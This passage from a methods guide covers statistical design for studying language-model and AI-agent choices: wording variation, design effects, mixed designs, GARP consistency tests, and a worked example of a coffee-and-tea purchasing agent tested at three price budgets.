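where σ_within is the standard deviation of answers to the same wording and σ_between is the standard deviation between wordings. With ρ = 0.1, the first ratio is 3. If writing and checking a new wording costs as much as 25 runs, the researcher should run each wording 15 times and then add as many wordings as the budget allows. The design effect is then 2.4, so the researcher needs 62 wordings, or 930 runs, to match 385 independent runs in a group.

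Using more than 50 wordings also makes the standard errors more reliable. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. It warns that in comparisons of 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Using the same wordings in both conditions can reduce the number of wordings needed. The researcher calculates the difference between conditions for each wording and then averages the differences, so a wording that favours the same option in both conditions does not add noise. If the rates in the two conditions vary equally between wordings and have a correlation of 0.5, using the same wordings halves the variance that comes from them.

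Lowering the temperature is not a good way to reduce noise. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. At temperature zero, that chance becomes either 0 or 100% for each question, which triples the variance between questions.

The wordings also have to vary the kind of answer requested, not only the phrasing. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), asking models to "recommend" a brand instead of "name" one changed their overall favourite in 38% of product categories. But two rewordings of the "recommend" question left the favourite unchanged in 34 to 36 of 39 categories. A researcher who tested 60 paraphrases of one question could therefore wrongly conclude that wording hardly matters.

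### Mixed designs

A mixed design gives each agent several menus but not all of them. Suppose each of 2,000 conversations contains five menus drawn at random from a set of 30, in random order. Any two menus appear together in about 46 conversations, which is enough for a rough comparison of choices from both. Any three appear together in only about five, so a researcher who wants to test a particular trio for cycles should assign those three menus together more often.

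The first choice in each conversation is worth analyzing separately because no earlier answer can have affected it. List notes that, in studies of people, the first period of a within-subject experiment is itself a between-subject experiment. It remains useful even if carryover biases the later periods. In this example, each menu comes first about 67 times. That is too few to detect a small effect on one menu, but the researcher can combine the menus to test whether first choices differ from later ones.

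When an agent has to keep its memory between menus, the order of the menus matters. List recommends a Latin square, in which every condition appears once in each position. For three budgets, A, B and C, the orders could be ABC, BCA and CAB. But B then always follows A unless it comes first, so the researcher cannot separate the effect of B from the effect of having just seen A. Using all six possible orders avoids this.

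Putting all the menus into one prompt is a poor substitute for a mixed design. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* compared presenting 25 budgets in a single prompt with presenting them one at a time in a conversation. The single prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average CCEI from 0.97 to 0.76 for choices about sharing money, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.98 to 0.74 for choices about risk. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.99 either way. The study recommends conversations because they resemble how people take part in experiments, but that is not a reason to avoid fresh contexts when studying a model's own choices.

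Results can also depend on how the researcher picks the menus. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* redrew its investment menus with ten random seeds. Each model's estimated position bias changed little between draws, but it sometimes differed from the estimate from a fixed set of evenly spread menus. A report should therefore state the rule for choosing menus as well as the number of menus.

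### A purchasing agent at three budgets

Suppose a company has an AI agent that spends $100 a month on coffee and tea and has six months of orders in its memory. The company wants to know whether the agent would buy less coffee if coffee became more expensive relative to tea, and whether its purchases follow one set of preferences. The first question is about an average effect, but the second requires choices from the same agent at several budgets.

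The researcher saves the agent's complete state and connects copies of it to a test shop, so every choice starts with the same memory and no order is real. The researcher states in the prompt that quality does not depend on price. The request has 62 versions, including some for placing an order and others for proposing one. The researcher runs each version 15 times at each of three budgets, for 2,790 runs in all. Coffee is listed first in about half of them.

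| Price per kilo (coffee, tea) | Runs that buy more coffee than tea |
|---|---|
| $10, $20 | 90% |
| $15, $15 | 60% |
| $20, $10 | 15% |

The share falls by 45 percentage points between the second and third budgets. The researcher calculates this difference for each wording and gets a 95% confidence interval of 41 to 49 points. Coffee becomes more expensive while tea becomes cheaper, so the report should attribute the fall to the change in relative prices, not to the price of coffee alone.

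For the second question, the researcher groups the runs into sets of three, one from each budget, all with the same wording. The budget lines all cross at the point where the agent buys equal amounts of tea and coffee, so a set violates GARP if the agent buys more tea than coffee at one budget but more coffee than tea at another where coffee is relatively more expensive. Suppose 8% of the sets violate GARP, compared with 33% for a random chooser.

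If the researcher had ignored the wordings and combined runs at random, the expected rate would have been 12%. Keeping the wording fixed gives a lower rate because some wordings lead the agent to buy more coffee at every price. Because the runs are independent, the 8% is not the share of copies with inconsistent preferences.

With these three budgets, a random chooser would pass the test two thirds of the time, so the researcher would need more budgets to claim that the agent maximises a utility function.

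Now suppose the vendor does not allow copies, and the researcher can observe only one real order from each of 1,200 companies' agents. The researcher assigns 400 agents at random to each budget and gets the same three percentages. They can still report the average effect of the price change across these agents, but can say little about consistency. An agent's choices can violate GARP only if it would buy more tea at the first budget or more coffee at the third. Only 10% of agents would do the first and 15% the second, so at most 25% of agents are inconsistent, and the share could be zero.

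The report on the company's own agent should state the model version and the dates of the runs, describe the saved memory, include every wording used, and give the share of invalid answers. The model version matters because shopping agents can differ widely. Allouah and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. The update that reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's row preference also shifted sales substantially between products.

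The company could then say that, across these wordings, its agent bought more coffee than tea in 60% of runs at equal prices and in 15% when coffee cost twice as much as tea. It could add the GARP result alongside the random benchmark. It should not say simply that the agent "prefers coffee", because its choice depends on the price.

### Matching the wording to the data

*From Prompts to Constructs* suggests stating the narrowest causal claims in the form "Under this exact wording, manipulation X affects output Y." The table gives similar forms for other claims.

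| Claim | Data needed | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| A model favours x over y under one prompt | Repeated fresh runs, with each option first in half of them | "Under this prompt, this version of the model picked x in 62% of runs." |
| A change affects choices under one prompt | Fresh runs assigned at random to each condition | "Under this exact wording, the change raised the share picking x by 10 points." |
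| The effect holds across wordings | Many varied wordings, with standard errors grouped by wording | "Across wordings of this kind, the change raised the share by 10 points on average." |
| One agent's choices fit an ordering | Enough crossing menus from that agent, in fresh contexts or restored copies, and a random benchmark | "The agent's choices from these 25 budgets fit one ordering. Random choices would do so less than 1% of the time." |
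| An agent stays consistent within a conversation | Several menus per conversation in random order, compared with fresh contexts | "Within conversations, 5% of sets of choices violated GARP, compared with 8% of sets from fresh contexts." |
| A change affects a population of agents | A random sample of deployments, each assigned at random to one condition | "The change lowered purchases by 10 points on average across these deployments." |
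| Some agents in a population are inconsistent | One randomly assigned menu per agent, and a lower bound above zero after allowing for sampling error | "At least 30% of these agents would make inconsistent choices. The data do not show which ones." |
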